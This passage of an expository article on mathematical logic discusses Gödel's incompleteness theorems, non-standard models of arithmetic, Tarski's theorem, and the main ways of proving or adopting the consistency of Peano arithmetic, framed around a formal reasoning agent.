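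U proves by induction that there is a smallest number coding a contradiction in PA, although no such number exists. Call this supposed number c. U proves that c is greater than a million, and greater than any other number we name. It also proves that c is even, because the prime coding gives every proof an even code. But there is no numeral n for which U proves c = n.

Suppose a program runs through 0, 1, 2 and so on, and stops when it finds a proof in PA of 0 = S0. U proves that the program will stop. An agent that relied on this theorem would wait for ever for the program to stop. No observation would refute the agent's theory, because U allows the program to stop later than any given time.

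### What a non-standard model supplies

By Gödel's earlier completeness theorem, every consistent theory of this kind has a model. A model is a collection of objects, with a zero, a successor operation, an addition and a multiplication, in which all the axioms hold. Since U is consistent, it has a model, and some element of that model satisfies Prf(x, 9450). This element can't be 0, 1, 2 or any other ordinary number, because U proves that none of those satisfies the formula. The model therefore contains at least one element beyond all the ordinary numbers, which makes it a non-standard model of arithmetic.

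If c is an extra element, so are c + 1, 2c and c − 1. Counting down from c never reaches an ordinary number, so there is no smallest extra element. PA's induction axioms allow this even though 0 is ordinary and the successor of an ordinary number is ordinary. The axioms cover only properties that a formula of arithmetic expresses, and no formula is true of exactly the ordinary elements of a non-standard model.

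In the model, c satisfies the formula for "codes a proof of 0 = S0". But c does not actually code a proof, because every proof is a finite list of sentences and so has an ordinary number as its code, and c is not an ordinary number. All of U's theorems are true in the model, though some are false of the ordinary numbers.

*Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Grobner, 2026) shows that the same happens in every consistent theory with somewhat more arithmetic than Robinson's, including PA. Each has a model in which no ordinary number codes a contradiction but some extra element appears to code one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes more generally that no theory to which Gödel's first theorem applies can have the ordinary numbers as its only model. An agent whose theory is PA therefore can't rule out elements like c by anything it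 proves.

### How much truth consistency buys

U is wrong about some things, but consistency still guarantees the truth of a large class of its theorems. Let T be any consistent theory that contains Robinson arithmetic. Then every Π1 theorem of T is true:

1. Suppose that T proves a false Π1 sentence π, "every number passes this check".
2. Since π is false, some particular number fails the check.
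3. So "some number fails this check" is a true Σ1 sentence, and Robinson arithmetic proves it.
4. T therefore proves both π and ¬π, and is inconsistent.

The converse also holds, since an inconsistent theory proves the false Π1 sentence 0 = S0. Assadi and Salehi (2020) note in *On the Truth of Gödelian and Rosserian Sentences* that these theories are consistent if and only if all their Π1 theorems are true.

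So if U proved that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, we could believe it, despite U's false axiom. But if U proved that there is an exception, we still wouldn't know whether any ordinary number is one, because the exception might exist only among the extra elements of non-standard models.

This helps explain why Hilbert cared so much about consistency. According to Raatikainen, Hilbert thought that only sentences of roughly the Π1 kind had real content, and that the rest of mathematics was a useful system of meaningless strings. On that view, consistency is enough to make a theory reliable. But an agent that needs to know whether a search will ever end needs a theory that is more than consistent.

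Σ1-soundness also guarantees the truth of any theorem of the form "for every x there is a y such that the pair passes a certain mechanical check". Suppose that a Σ1-sound agent proves that for every number there is a larger pair of primes that differ by 2. Then for each particular number it also proves that there is a larger pair. Each of these theorems is Σ1 and therefore true, so the general statement is true as well. Assadi and Salehi give this argument for all sentences of this form.

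### Between consistent and sound

U is consistent but not Σ1-sound, because it proves ¬Con(PA), a false Σ1 sentence. Lajevardi and Salehi (2023), in *On a fallacy concerning I-am-unprovable sentences*, credit Georg Kreisel with an example of a theory that is Σ1-sound but not sound. His example uses a sentence K that is true if and only if PA + K is ω-inconsistent. The diagonal lemma gives such a sentence because ω-inconsistency depends only on which sentences have proofs, so a formula of arithmetic can express it.

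If K were true, all the axioms of PA + K would be true, so the theory would be sound and therefore ω-consistent, which would make K false. So K is false, and PA + K is ω-consistent despite having a false axiom. It is also Σ1-sound. If it proved a false Σ1 sentence, it would prove that some number passes a check and also prove of each number that it fails, which would make it ω-inconsistent.

Not proving its own inconsistency is a stronger condition on T than consistency, but a weaker one than Σ1-soundness. Cheng (2020), in *On the Depth of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem*, reports that T leaves G undecided exactly when it meets this condition, or equivalently, when T + Con(T) is consistent. U fails the condition. PA plus the axiom "PA proves ¬Con(PA)" meets it, although that axiom is a false Σ1 sentence. If this theory did prove its own inconsistency, the laws of GL would give a proof in PA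 of □□⊥ → □⊥, where □ means provability in PA. By Löb's theorem, PA would then prove □⊥, which is false. Above Σ1-soundness there are infinitely many stronger conditions, one for each extra alternation of "for every" and "there is" at the front of a sentence. Assadi and Salehi point out that none of these conditions guarantees the next.

### Tarski's theorem

The property of having a proof in T has a formula in the language of arithmetic. Truth does not. Alfred Tarski's theorem states that there is no formula True(x) of arithmetic such that, for every arithmetical sentence A, True(⌜A⌝) holds of the ordinary numbers if and only if A does. The proof needs only the diagonal lemma:

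1. Suppose that there is such a formula True(x).
2. The diagonal lemma, applied to ¬True(x), gives a sentence L for which L ↔ ¬True(⌜L⌝) is true.
3. By the supposition, L ↔ True(⌜L⌝) is also true.
4. So True(⌜L⌝) holds if and only if it does not hold, which is impossible.

Incompleteness follows because an arithmetical formula can define provability in T, but none can define arithmetical truth. The provable sentences therefore can't be exactly the true ones. So if T is sound, it fails to prove some truth, though this argument doesn't produce an example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gödel first reached incompleteness this way in 1930. He then worked hard to remove truth from his proof, because some members of the Vienna Circle, the philosophical group around him, considered the notion of truth suspect or even nonsensical.

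Tarski's theorem also explains why an agent can't state its own soundness in a single sentence, as it can its consistency. Con(T) is the statement that T doesn't prove 0 = S0. Soundness would be "for every x, if x codes a theorem of T, then x codes a truth", but no formula in the agent's language expresses "x codes a truth". Such a formula does exist for Σ1 sentences alone, so the agent can state its Σ1-soundness in one sentence. To express full soundness, it needs the scheme □φ → φ, which has one reflection principle for each sentence φ.

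No single sentence consistent with T can replace that scheme. Suppose that T + σ proves □φ → φ for every φ, where □ means provability in T. One instance is □¬σ → ¬σ. Since σ is an axiom of T + σ, the theory proves ¬□¬σ, which amounts to the consistency of T + σ. By the second incompleteness theorem, T + σ is then inconsistent, so T refutes σ.

### When the Gödel sentence is true

By definition, Con(T) is true exactly when T is consistent. The same holds for the sentence G of the last section. If T is inconsistent, it proves every sentence, including G, so G is false. Lajevardi and Salehi (2016) prove this equivalence in *On Arithmetical Truth of the Self-Referential Sentences* for every sentence P such that P ↔ ¬□P is both provable in T and true.

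ML was inconsistent, so its Gödel sentence was false, "whatever one's intuitions were", as Raatikainen puts it. U's Gödel sentence is true because U is consistent, even though U proves the sentence's negation.

People often argue for G more directly: G states that it is unprovable, it is unprovable, and so it is true. Gödel himself argued like this in the informal introduction to his 1931 paper. Lajevardi and Salehi show that this form of argument is invalid, and U provides a simple counterexample. U proves 0 ≠ S0, and it also proves □(0 = S0). It therefore proves

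0 = S0 ↔ ¬□(0 = S0)

because it refutes both sides. By the usual standard, then, the sentence 0 = S0 states its own unprovability in U. It is indeed unprovable in U, but it is false. The argument fails because this equivalence, though a theorem of U, is not true. Gödel's own case escapes the objection, since his sentence is Π1 and he assumed ω-consistency.

Lajevardi and Salehi also prove that the sentences equivalent in T to their own unprovability in T are all true if and only if T is sound. If G is such a sentence and T has a false theorem τ, then τ ∧ G is another, because T proves it equivalent to G. But τ ∧ G is false because τ is false.

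So to "see" that G is true, one has to know that T is consistent. Raatikainen concludes that we have exactly as much reason to believe G as to believe that T is consistent. He considers the evidence for consistency overwhelming for elementary arithmetic, but much weaker for set theories that postulate certain enormous infinite sets, where we have only an apparently coherent idea and the fact that nobody has yet derived a contradiction. In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, the philosopher David Chalmers says that Lucas's argument fails here because we may be unable to see that a system as complex as a human brain is consistent.

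One can also show that G is true without considering what it means. Raatikainen (2000), in *Truth of G*, observes that any Π1 sentence that T neither proves nor refutes must be true, because if it were false, T would refute it. This argument takes no special insight, but it still requires T to be consistent, since an inconsistent T leaves no sentence undecided.

### What entitles us to call it true

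Philosophers disagree about what justifies the step from accepting PA to accepting Con(PA), and with it G. The dispute grew out of deflationism, the view that calling a sentence true adds nothing of substance to asserting it. Stewart Shapiro in 1998 and Jeffrey Ketland in 1999 used Gödel's theorems against this view. They argued that if deflationism is right, adding a truth predicate to PA should yield no new theorems about numbers.

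In *Deflationism and the Godel phenomena*, a message to a logicians' mailing list, Ketland (2005) compares two ways of adding a truth predicate to PA. The thin way adds a new symbol True and, for each arithmetical sentence A, the axiom True(⌜A⌝) ↔ A. This doesn't conflict with Tarski's theorem, because the new symbol is not a formula of arithmetic. The resulting theory proves nothing new about numbers, but it doesn't prove that all theorems of PA are true either. The other way adds Tarski's rules, which settle the truth of a complex sentence from the truth of simpler ones, and lets the new symbol occur in induction axioms. This theory proves that PA's axioms are true and that PA's rules preserve truth, so all PA's theorems are true. Since 0 = S0 is not true, PA does not prove it, and Con(PA) and G follow. Ketland concludes that an adequate theory of truth can't be deflationary.

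Neil Tennant replied that a deflationist can reach G without mentioning truth, by accepting reflection principles directly. Tennant (2005) holds that such principles are new axioms that "become evident", in Gödel's phrase, with no need for a substantial theory of truth. In the same exchange, Franzen (2005) summarises Tennant's reasoning: someone willing to assert whatever he has proved in PA should also be willing to assert whatever he has proved to be provable in PA. Franzen finds this "grossly insufficient", because being willing to assert 0 = 1 on learning that PA proves it is no reason to think that PA doesn't prove it. Ketland suspects that Tennant's reasoner tacitly assumes his own consistency or soundness. Piazza and Pulcini, in *A deflationary account of the truth of the Gödel sentence G*, also reject Tennant's account, but they agree with him that our conviction that G is true needs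 only a deflationary notion of truth.

U supports Franzen's objection. An agent whose theory is U asserts whatever it has proved, and it has proved that 0 = S0 has a proof in U. If it reasoned as Tennant recommends, it would assert 0 = S0 and become inconsistent. Adding Tarski's rules to U would also make it inconsistent, because they yield a proof of Con(U), which contradicts U's theorem ¬Con(U). Both methods extend confidence in the axioms to confidence in their consistency, and both can lead to inconsistency if the axioms are false. The initial confidence has to come from somewhere else, and Ketland allows that for PA it might even rest on empirical evidence, which later evidence could overturn.

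## How a stronger system proves the agent consistent

PA does not prove Con(PA), but other theories do. Their proofs are ordinary mathematics that anyone can check line by line. Each proof uses an assumption that PA lacks, so its value depends on the reasons for believing that assumption.

### Numbers built from sets

Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, ZF, is the standard system of axioms for sets. Its language has no symbols for zero or addition, but it can build the numbers out of sets. Let 0 be the empty set, and let the successor of x be the set that contains x and all the members of x. Then 1 is {0}, 2 is {0, 1} and 3 is {0, 1, 2}. One of the axioms, the axiom of infinity, says that some set contains 0 and also contains the successor of each of its members. The smallest such set, ω, contains the numbers and nothing else. ZF then proves Con(PA) as follows:

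1. The axioms of PA hold in ω. Induction holds because any subset of ω that contains 0, and the successor of each of its members, is the whole of ω.
2. The rules of logic lead from sentences that hold in ω only to other sentences that hold in ω.
3. So every theorem of PA holds in ω.
4. The sentence 0 = S0 does not hold in ω, because the empty set is not {0}.
5. So PA does not prove 0 = S0.

This proof can define "holds in ω" by a formula of set theory. Tarski's theorem rules out only a definition of arithmetical truth by a formula of arithmetic, so it does not block the proof.

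The ZF proof of Con(PA) depends on the axiom of infinity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, set theory without that axiom is only as strong as PA, so it cannot prove Con(PA) either. A person who accepts the ZF proof therefore has to accept that an infinite set exists, which PA does not assume.

### Gentzen's descent

In 1936 the German logician Gerhard Gentzen found a consistency proof that uses a claim about ordinals instead of infinite sets. Ordinals continue the counting numbers past all the finite ones. After 0, 1, 2, … comes ω, then ω + 1, ω + 2, …, then ω·2, and eventually ω².

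A game with coins shows how ordinals work. A player has some gold and silver coins. On each turn she either gives up a silver coin or exchanges a gold coin for as many silver coins as she likes. The game ends when she has no coins left. If she starts with one gold coin, nobody can say in advance how long the game will last, since she might ask for a billion silver coins. But it has to end, because she can exchange gold only finitely many times, and between exchanges her silver only decreases. The ordinal ω·g + s measures a position with g gold coins and s silver ones. Every move lowers this ordinal, even a move that leaves her with far more coins than before.

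If we add platinum coins, which she can exchange for any amount of gold and silver, the positions need ordinals up to ω³. More complicated games need powers of ω whose exponents also contain ω. The ordinal ε0 is the smallest ordinal greater than all the towers ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. Each ordinal below ε0 has a finite expression, and we can compute which of two expressions stands for the smaller ordinal. We can therefore code the expressions as numbers and make statements about these ordinals in PA.

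Gentzen assigned an ordinal below ε0 to every proof in PA. He also described a mechanical step that turns any proof of a contradiction into another proof of a contradiction with a smaller ordinal. For instance, where a proof uses induction to reach φ(5), the step may replace the induction with five separate inferences leading up from φ(0). Where a proof makes a detour through a complicated sentence, the step may replace it with detours through simpler ones. The new proof can be much longer than the old one, but its ordinal is smaller. If PA were inconsistent, repeating the step would give an endless descent through the ordinals below ε0. No such descent exists, so PA is consistent.

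PA can carry out all of this argument except its last premise, that no mechanical procedure descends for ever below ε0. For each single ordinal below ε0, PA proves that no mechanical procedure descends from it for ever. But PA does not prove this for all of these ordinals at once, because it would then prove Con(PA).

The rest of the argument needs only primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA), a weak theory that allows induction only for properties that can be checked by mechanical calculation. PRA with the premise about ε0 proves Con(PA), but it is not simply a stronger theory than PA, because it lacks induction for complicated formulas and so cannot prove some of PA's theorems.

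### Truth and reflection

The remaining proof of Con(PA), which Ketland used against deflationism, adds a truth predicate to PA with Tarski's rules. It shows by induction on the number of lines that every proof in PA ends in a truth. PA's own induction axioms do not cover this step, because the formula used in the induction contains the word "true". Tarski's rules alone yield no new theorems about numbers, so the proof must also assume induction for formulas containing "true".

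One can also add the conclusion of this argument directly, as a reflection principle. Halbach (2026), in *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, distinguishes several statements of soundness:

- Con(PA) itself, which he treats as a minimal condition.
- Local reflection, the scheme □φ → φ for every sentence φ.
- Uniform reflection, which says for each formula φ(x): for every number x, if PA proves φ of x, then φ(x).
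- Global reflection, the single sentence "everything PA proves is true", which needs a truth predicate.

Since Con(PA) is itself an instance of local reflection, a proof from that scheme assumes its own conclusion.

### Why the agent cannot use these proofs

The proof of Con(PA) in ZF is a finite list of sentences, so "ZF proves Con(PA)" is a true Σ1 sentence, and PA proves it. An agent whose theory is PA therefore knows that set theory proves it consistent. It can also reason as follows:

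1. Suppose that PA is inconsistent.
2. Then some number codes a proof of 0 = S0 in PA. ZF can check that number, so ZF proves ¬Con(PA).
3. But ZF also proves Con(PA).
4. So ZF is inconsistent.

The agent thus proves Con(ZF) → Con(PA). To derive Con(PA) from this, it would also have to prove Con(ZF). If PA is consistent, the second incompleteness theorem rules that out, because a proof of Con(ZF) in PA would give a proof of Con(PA). The agent can check every step of the set theorist's proof, but it can't adopt the conclusion because it lacks the axioms the proof starts from.

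The agent can trust ZF's proof of Con(PA) without believing in infinite sets. It needs only the consistency of ZF, because Con(PA) is a Π1 sentence and every Π1 theorem of a consistent theory is true. But the consistency of ZF is a stronger assumption than the consistency of PA. Similarly, the agent can use Gentzen's proof to show that PA is consistent if no computable sequence of ordinals below ε0 descends forever, but it cannot prove that condition. An agent with a strong theory can, however, prove the consistency of a successor whose theory is sufficiently weaker.

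### What the outside proof is worth to a doubter

The proof in ZF should not reassure a person who seriously doubts that PA is consistent. By the argument just given, any contradiction in PA would produce one in ZF, and ZF might be inconsistent even if PA is consistent, so she should doubt ZF at least as much.

Brauer (2022), in *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis*, makes a similar point about two set theories. Standard set theory proves the consistency of Zermelo's older system, which lacks the axiom of replacement. If someone is certain of the older system but not of replacement, the proof cannot make her certain that the older system is consistent. The philosopher Tyler Burge, quoted by Horsten (2021) in *On Reflection*, goes further. He regards our belief that arithmetic is consistent as knowledge but thinks no proof adds much to our grounds for it.

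Whether the proof by truth can give someone a reason to believe that a theory is consistent depends on a general dispute about justification. Conservatives hold that when a wall looks red to someone, she is justified in believing that it is red only if she already has some reason to think the lighting is normal. Liberals hold that she needs no such reason, as long as she has no reason to think the lighting is abnormal. In *Soundness arguments and transmission*, Zicchetti (2023) applies this distinction to arguments that derive a theory's consistency from its soundness. Such arguments can give a person a reason to believe that the theory is consistent if liberals are right, but not if conservatives are, because then she already needed a reason to believe in its consistency before she was justified in believing its axioms.

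Gentzen's proof has a better chance of reassuring someone who doubts PA, because it does not assume all of PA. A person might accept calculation, and induction for properties that can be checked mechanically, but distrust induction for properties defined by "for every number there is a number such that for every number …". Gentzen replaces all of those distrusted inductions with one claim about descending sequences of finite expressions. Waxman reports in *Did Gentzen Prove the Consistency of Arithmetic?* that Gentzen believed he had provided a "real vindication" of PA. Many later mathematicians and philosophers, however, have called the proof circular or useless for justifying its conclusion.

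Whether the proof is circular depends on how one knows that every descent below ε0 ends. In the coin game one can see this directly. For ω^ω, and for each higher tower, the usual argument is an induction on a more complicated property than the last, and these are the inductions that the doubter distrusts. So the proof can help her only if she understands the ordinals below ε0 in some other way, for instance by directly grasping how their expressions are built up. The proof probably adds little for anyone who learned about ε0 in the usual way. Unlike the proof in ZF, though, it shows exactly which assumption has to be added to elementary calculation.

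### The agent adopts its own consistency

An agent that cannot prove Con(PA) could still adopt it as an axiom. Let PA₁ be PA + Con(PA). If PA is sound, so is PA₁, and PA₁ proves a truth that PA cannot. But PA₁ is a different theory with its own consistency statement, Con(PA₁), which it does not prove.

If the agent adopted the axiom "the theory I will have after adopting this axiom is consistent", which the diagonal lemma lets it construct, the resulting theory would prove its own consistency and so be inconsistent. The agent must instead add consistency statements one at a time, moving to PA₂ = PA₁ + Con(PA₁), then PA₃, and so on. It can also combine the axioms of all these theories into one theory, PA_ω. A proof in PA_ω uses only finitely many axioms, so if PA_ω contained a contradiction, one of the earlier theories would too. But PA_ω does not prove Con(PA_ω), and adding that sentence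 gives PA_(ω+1).

Alan Turing studied such sequences in 1939. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ordinal logics* (1998) defines an ordinal logic as a "uniform effective means" of associating a formal system with each effective representation of an ordinal. The representation matters because a theory with infinitely many axioms needs a program to list them, and its consistency statement refers to that program.

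Turing proved a surprising result about these sequences: for every true Π1 sentence, there is a program whose theory at stage ω + 1 proves it. This sounds like a way round incompleteness. To see why it isn't, let γ be "every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes", and write a program that lists the axioms of a theory A. The program lists the axioms of PA, and meanwhile checks the even numbers one after another. As long as they pass, it also lists Con(PA), Con(PA₁), Con(PA₂) and so on. If it ever finds an even number that fails, it lists Con(A), the consistency statement for the very theory whose axioms it is listing. PA can now reason about A:

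1. Suppose that γ is false. Then the program finds an exception and lists Con(A).
2. A therefore proves its own consistency, so it is inconsistent.
3. So if A is consistent, γ is true.

Since PA proves Con(A) → γ, the theory A + Con(A) proves γ. If γ is true, the program never finds an exception, so A has exactly the axioms of PA_ω. Then A + Con(A) is a theory at stage ω + 1 that proves γ, as Turing's result guarantees.

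But nobody learns from this whether γ is true. A person who trusts PA has good reason to trust PA_ω, and so to accept that it is consistent. To accept Con(A) on the same grounds, she has to know that A is PA_ω. That requires knowing that the program will never find an exception, which is γ. If γ were false, A + Con(A) would still prove it, because A + Con(A) would be inconsistent. *Progressions of theories*, a 2003 message to a logicians' mailing list, states that, in general, a theory in such a sequence expresses part of our knowledge if we know that its label stands for an ordinal.

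No single program works for every γ either. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024) note in *Feferman's completeness theorem* that if one program's theory proved every true Π1 sentence, the result would be a consistent formal system that Gödel's theorem rules out.

### What Goodstein's theorem needs

Turing also considered sequences that add local reflection at each step. These do not prove every true sentence of arithmetic, although he conjectured that they eventually would. A theorem about whole numbers that the English logician Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 shows why.

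To form a Goodstein sequence, write a number as a sum of powers of 2, and write the exponents in the same way. Replace every 2 with a 3 and subtract 1. Write the result in powers of 3, replace every 3 with a 4, subtract 1, and continue. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it begins like this:

| Number | Written in the current base | With ω in place of the base |
|---|---|---|
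| 4 | 2² | ω^ω |
| 26 | 2·3² + 2·3 + 2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2 |
| 41 | 2·4² + 2·4 + 1 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1 |
| 60 | 2·5² + 2·5 | ω²·2 + ω·2 |
| 83 | 2·6² + 6 + 5 | ω²·2 + ω + 5 |

The numbers rise for an extremely long time, but Goodstein proved that every such sequence reaches 0. The one that starts from 4 takes a number of steps with more than 120 million digits. His proof uses the ordinals in the last column. Changing the base doesn't change the ordinal, and subtracting 1 lowers it, so a sequence that never reached 0 would give an endless descent through the ordinals below ε0, which is impossible.

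Let g(x) be "the Goodstein sequence that starts from x reaches 0". For each number n, g(n) is a true Σ1 sentence, so PA proves it. PA also proves that it has a proof of g(n) for every n, because a simple program can write out the proof for any given n, and PA can verify that the program always works. But Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA does not prove "for every x, g(x)". The agent therefore knows that it has a proof for each starting number, but cannot conclude that every sequence reaches 0. Uniform reflection allows that conclusion by adding the axiom that for every x, if PA proves g(x), then g(x).

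Local reflection is not enough. PA does not prove Goodstein's theorem even if we give it all the true Π1 sentences as extra axioms, and local reflection follows from those axioms:

1. Take any instance □φ → φ. If PA proves φ, then PA proves the instance too.
2. If PA does not prove φ, then ¬□φ is a true Π1 sentence, and it implies the instance.

The same reasoning applies at every later stage, as long as the stages follow a genuine ordinal. So the agent cannot prove Goodstein's theorem by adding consistency statements or local reflection, however often it adds them.

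In 1962 Feferman used uniform reflection instead, and proved that every true sentence of arithmetic becomes provable at some stage. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) gives a bound that places this stage below ε0. But the proof uses Turing's technique of encoding the truth of a sentence in the program that represents the ordinal, so it has the same drawback. Feferman also showed that there are single paths through the representations of ordinals along which all the truths of arithmetic become provable. But identifying such a path is harder than identifying the set of arithmetical truths, so an agent would need to know more to find one than it could learn by following it.

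When the agent uses only natural representations of ordinals, such as the expressions for ordinals below ε0, the number of reflection steps needed to obtain a theory does reflect the theory's strength, as Pakhomov and colleagues note. A common restriction lets the agent go on to an ordinal only after it has proved that every descent from that ordinal ends. Halbach says that an agent starting from PA can then reach at least every level below ε0. The resulting theories are stronger than PA but still incomplete.

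### Does accepting a theory commit one to its consistency?

All these extensions assume that an agent that accepts PA also has a reason to accept Con(PA) or something stronger. In 2015 the philosopher Walter Dean named this assumption the implicit commitment thesis and criticised it. The thesis is that anyone who accepts the axioms of a mathematical theory is thereby committed to certain sentences that the axioms do not prove. Its supporters mean different things by "committed". In *Reflecting on believability*, Głowacki and Łełyk (2024) distinguish a strong reading, on which one is obliged to accept these sentences, from a weaker one, on which one is entitled to accept them.

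Łełyk and Nicolai (2022), in *A theory of implicit commitment*, set out to derive the commitment from two modest principles. They call one of them invariance: if a simple procedure turns every proof from axioms B into a proof from axioms A, then accepting A commits one to everything that accepting B does. The other is axiomatic reflection: if a weak theory of syntax proves that every instance of a general claim is an axiom, then accepting the axioms commits one to the general claim. Applied to consistency, the derivation runs as follows:

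1. For each number n, let c(n) be the sentence "n does not code a proof of 0 = S0 in PA".
2. A weak theory can show that PA proves every c(n). If n does not code such a proof, PA can check this. If n does, then PA is inconsistent and proves everything, including c(n).
3. Let PA′ be PA with all the sentences c(n) as additional axioms. A simple procedure turns proofs in PA′ into proofs in PA, so by invariance, accepting PA commits one to everything that accepting PA′ does.
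4. Every c(n) is an axiom of PA′. By axiomatic reflection, one is committed to "for every n, c(n)", which is Con(PA).

A slightly longer version yields uniform reflection for PA. Neither principle is enough by itself, because one can satisfy either without going beyond PA's theorems. Łełyk and Nicolai also argue that axiomatic reflection carries less risk than uniform reflection, since one can check mechanically whether a sentence is an axiom. They conclude that anyone justified in believing PA is also justified in believing uniform reflection for it. In a sequel, *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023), they repeat the operation and obtain every level of uniform reflection below ω².

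The principles are stronger in combination than they look separately. Invariance lets us turn theorems into axioms, so it matters much less that axiomatic reflection applies only to axioms. If an agent's theory is U, the consistent theory PA + ¬Con(PA), the same four steps commit the agent to Con(PA), which contradicts one of its axioms. Łełyk and Nicolai accept that theories of this kind have inconsistent commitments, and nobody has a good reason to believe U. But then this derivation, like Tennant's and Ketland's, is only as good as the original reasons for believing the axioms.

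Brauer defends the thesis differently, by appeal to certainty, which he understands as having no mathematical grounds for doubt. Suppose someone is certain of a theory's axioms. To doubt □φ → φ, she would have to take seriously a case in which the axioms prove φ but φ is false. In any such case one of the axioms would be false, and she has no grounds for doubting them. So she is in a position to be certain of □φ → φ too. Brauer gives Robinson arithmetic, the fragment of PA without induction, as an example of a theory that deserves such certainty.

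He points out that the argument does not extend to ordinary justified belief. If it did, nobody could be justified in believing an inconsistent theory, yet Quine presumably had good reasons for the axioms of ML before Rosser found the contradiction. For theories we are not certain of, some philosophers settle for a weaker claim. Horsten argues that working in a theory presupposes its consistency, and that we may be entitled to believe the theory is consistent without having justified that belief.

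Dean objects that some respectable positions in the philosophy of mathematics support a theory and nothing beyond it. He calls such a theory epistemically stable. One of his examples is finitism, the view that only finite constructions make sense. According to William Tait's influential analysis, finitists can accept exactly the theorems of PRA. Brauer replies that finitists can accept each axiom of PRA but cannot grasp PRA as a whole, because doing so requires a general notion of function that they reject. They never accept the theory under a description of its axioms, so the thesis does not apply to them.

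Dean's other example is Daniel Isaacson's view that PA contains all the truths one can perceive directly from a grasp of the natural numbers. Isaacson says that one also needs the concepts of provability and consistency to see that the Gödel sentence is true. Brauer partly agrees. He accepts that a clever animal that reasons with the axioms of PA but has no general concept of proof has no commitment to reflection, so he restricts the thesis to creatures that have the concept. Łełyk and Nicolai don't make this concession, because they think nobody can accept PA without some notion of what counts as an axiom of PA, and their derivation needs only that notion. Brauer's restriction seems reasonable for people, but it is harder to apply to a formal agent, which has a formula for provability and may or may not have the concept as well.

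Halbach raises a different problem, which he calls the overthinking objection. He starts with PA and adds a truth predicate that also applies to sentences containing the word "true", with Tarski's rules for "not", "and" and "every". This theory proves nothing new about numbers, and he finds it reasonable. He then adds the statement that everything the theory proves is true, and repeats the step for each new theory through every finite stage. The combined theory is ω-inconsistent, and repeating the step once more makes it inconsistent. If accepting a theory committed us to every stage of reflection on it, accepting the starting theory would commit us to every sentence. He allows that a defender might call the starting theory unreasonable, but the defender would then have to explain what makes a theory unreasonable.

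He suspects that implicit commitment is "a delusion". He thinks people who accept PA soon assume that some structure satisfies it, or adopt a theory of truth for it. They use these additions to piece together an informal proof that PA is sound, forget that they used them, and take the conclusion to have been implicit in PA all along. If he is right, they reach Con(PA) by informal versions of the proofs in set theory and truth theory, and an agent that has only the axioms of PA is not committed to its own consistency.

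## Weaker and altered statements of consistency that an agent can prove

An agent whose theory is PA cannot prove Con(PA), or any sentence that PA proves equivalent to it. But PA does prove other sentences that look like statements of its own consistency, and some logicians think the agent should have been trying to prove one of these instead. One test of such a sentence is whether it would be false if the agent's theory T were inconsistent. Con(T) passes because it is true exactly when T is consistent.

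For each number n, PA proves ¬Prf(n, 9450) by a single calculation. The agent can therefore show that any particular list of sentences is not a proof of 0 = S0, but these results don't let it show this for all lists at once. To prove something more general, the agent needs a reason why its proofs don't end in falsehoods, and so it needs some notion of truth.

### Truth up to a fixed complexity

Tarski's theorem rules out a formula that picks out all arithmetical truths, but for each fixed level of complexity there is a formula that picks out the true sentences up to that level. Logicians measure complexity by the blocks of quantifiers at the front of a sentence. A Σ1 sentence has one block of "there is a number". A Σ2 sentence adds a block of "for every number" after it, a Σ3 sentence adds another block of "there is a number", and so on. Every arithmetical sentence is equivalent to one of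 these.

Let Tr₁ be the truth formula for Σ1 sentences, which means that some number passes the check that the sentence describes. A Σ2 sentence means that some number makes a certain Π1 sentence true, and a Π1 sentence is true if its negation, which is Σ1, is not. So we can define Tr₂ from Tr₁, then Tr₃ from Tr₂, and so on. These formulas are partial truth definitions. For every Σn sentence φ, PA proves

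Trₙ(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ

The liar sentence leads to no contradiction here. Trₙ is itself a Σn formula, so a sentence equivalent to "this sentence does not satisfy Trₙ" begins with "for every number" and is outside the range of Trₙ. But each formula in the series is more complex than the last, and no single formula can replace them all.

In 1952 the Polish logician Andrzej Mostowski showed that PA proves the consistency of every finite part of itself. Let PA[k] be the theory that has only the first k axioms of PA. The proof of Con(PA[k]) in PA goes roughly like this:

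1. Some Trₙ covers all k axioms and their parts. PA proves the axioms, so it also proves that they satisfy Trₙ.
2. Suppose that PA[k] proves 0 = S0. PA can show that this proof has a version without detours, in which every line consists of parts of the axioms or of 0 = S0. So Trₙ covers every line.
3. The rules of logic lead from sentences that satisfy Trₙ only to others that do. By induction on the number of lines, every line satisfies Trₙ.
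4. But 0 = S0 does not satisfy Trₙ, so PA[k] does not prove it.

This proof needs only PA's own induction axioms, because Trₙ is a formula of arithmetic, whereas the last section's proof of Con(PA) needed induction for a new truth predicate.

PA therefore proves Con(PA[1]), Con(PA[2]) and so on, but not "for every k, Con(PA[k])". The general sentence is equivalent to Con(PA), because a proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many axioms. Each Con(PA[k]) passes the test, since it is false if the first k axioms are inconsistent. But its proof in PA gives someone who doubts those axioms no reason to trust them, because it uses them along with others. If PA[k] could prove everything that PA proves, it would prove its own consistency, so no finite part of PA is equivalent to the whole.

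### Artemov's selector proof

The logician Sergei Artemov thinks that the agent can prove more than this. Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, starts from Hilbert's description of a consistency proof. Hilbert wanted an operation that takes any given derivation and shows that it contains no contradiction, together with a proof that the operation always succeeds. Artemov generalises this to any series of sentences F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on. A selector proof of the series in T consists of

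- a computable procedure s, the selector, which turns each number n into a proof of F(n) in T;
- a proof in T that s always works, that is, a proof of ∀x Prf(s(x), ⌜F(x)⌝), where ⌜F(x)⌝ is the code of the sentence that F gives for the number x.

According to Artemov, mathematicians use selector proofs all the time without naming them. Complete induction is the principle that if a property holds of a number whenever it holds of all smaller numbers, then it holds of every number. PA can't express this for all formulas in one sentence, so textbooks give a recipe for deriving it for any given formula, and everyone can see that the recipe works. If we say that PA proves complete induction, we have accepted a selector proof.

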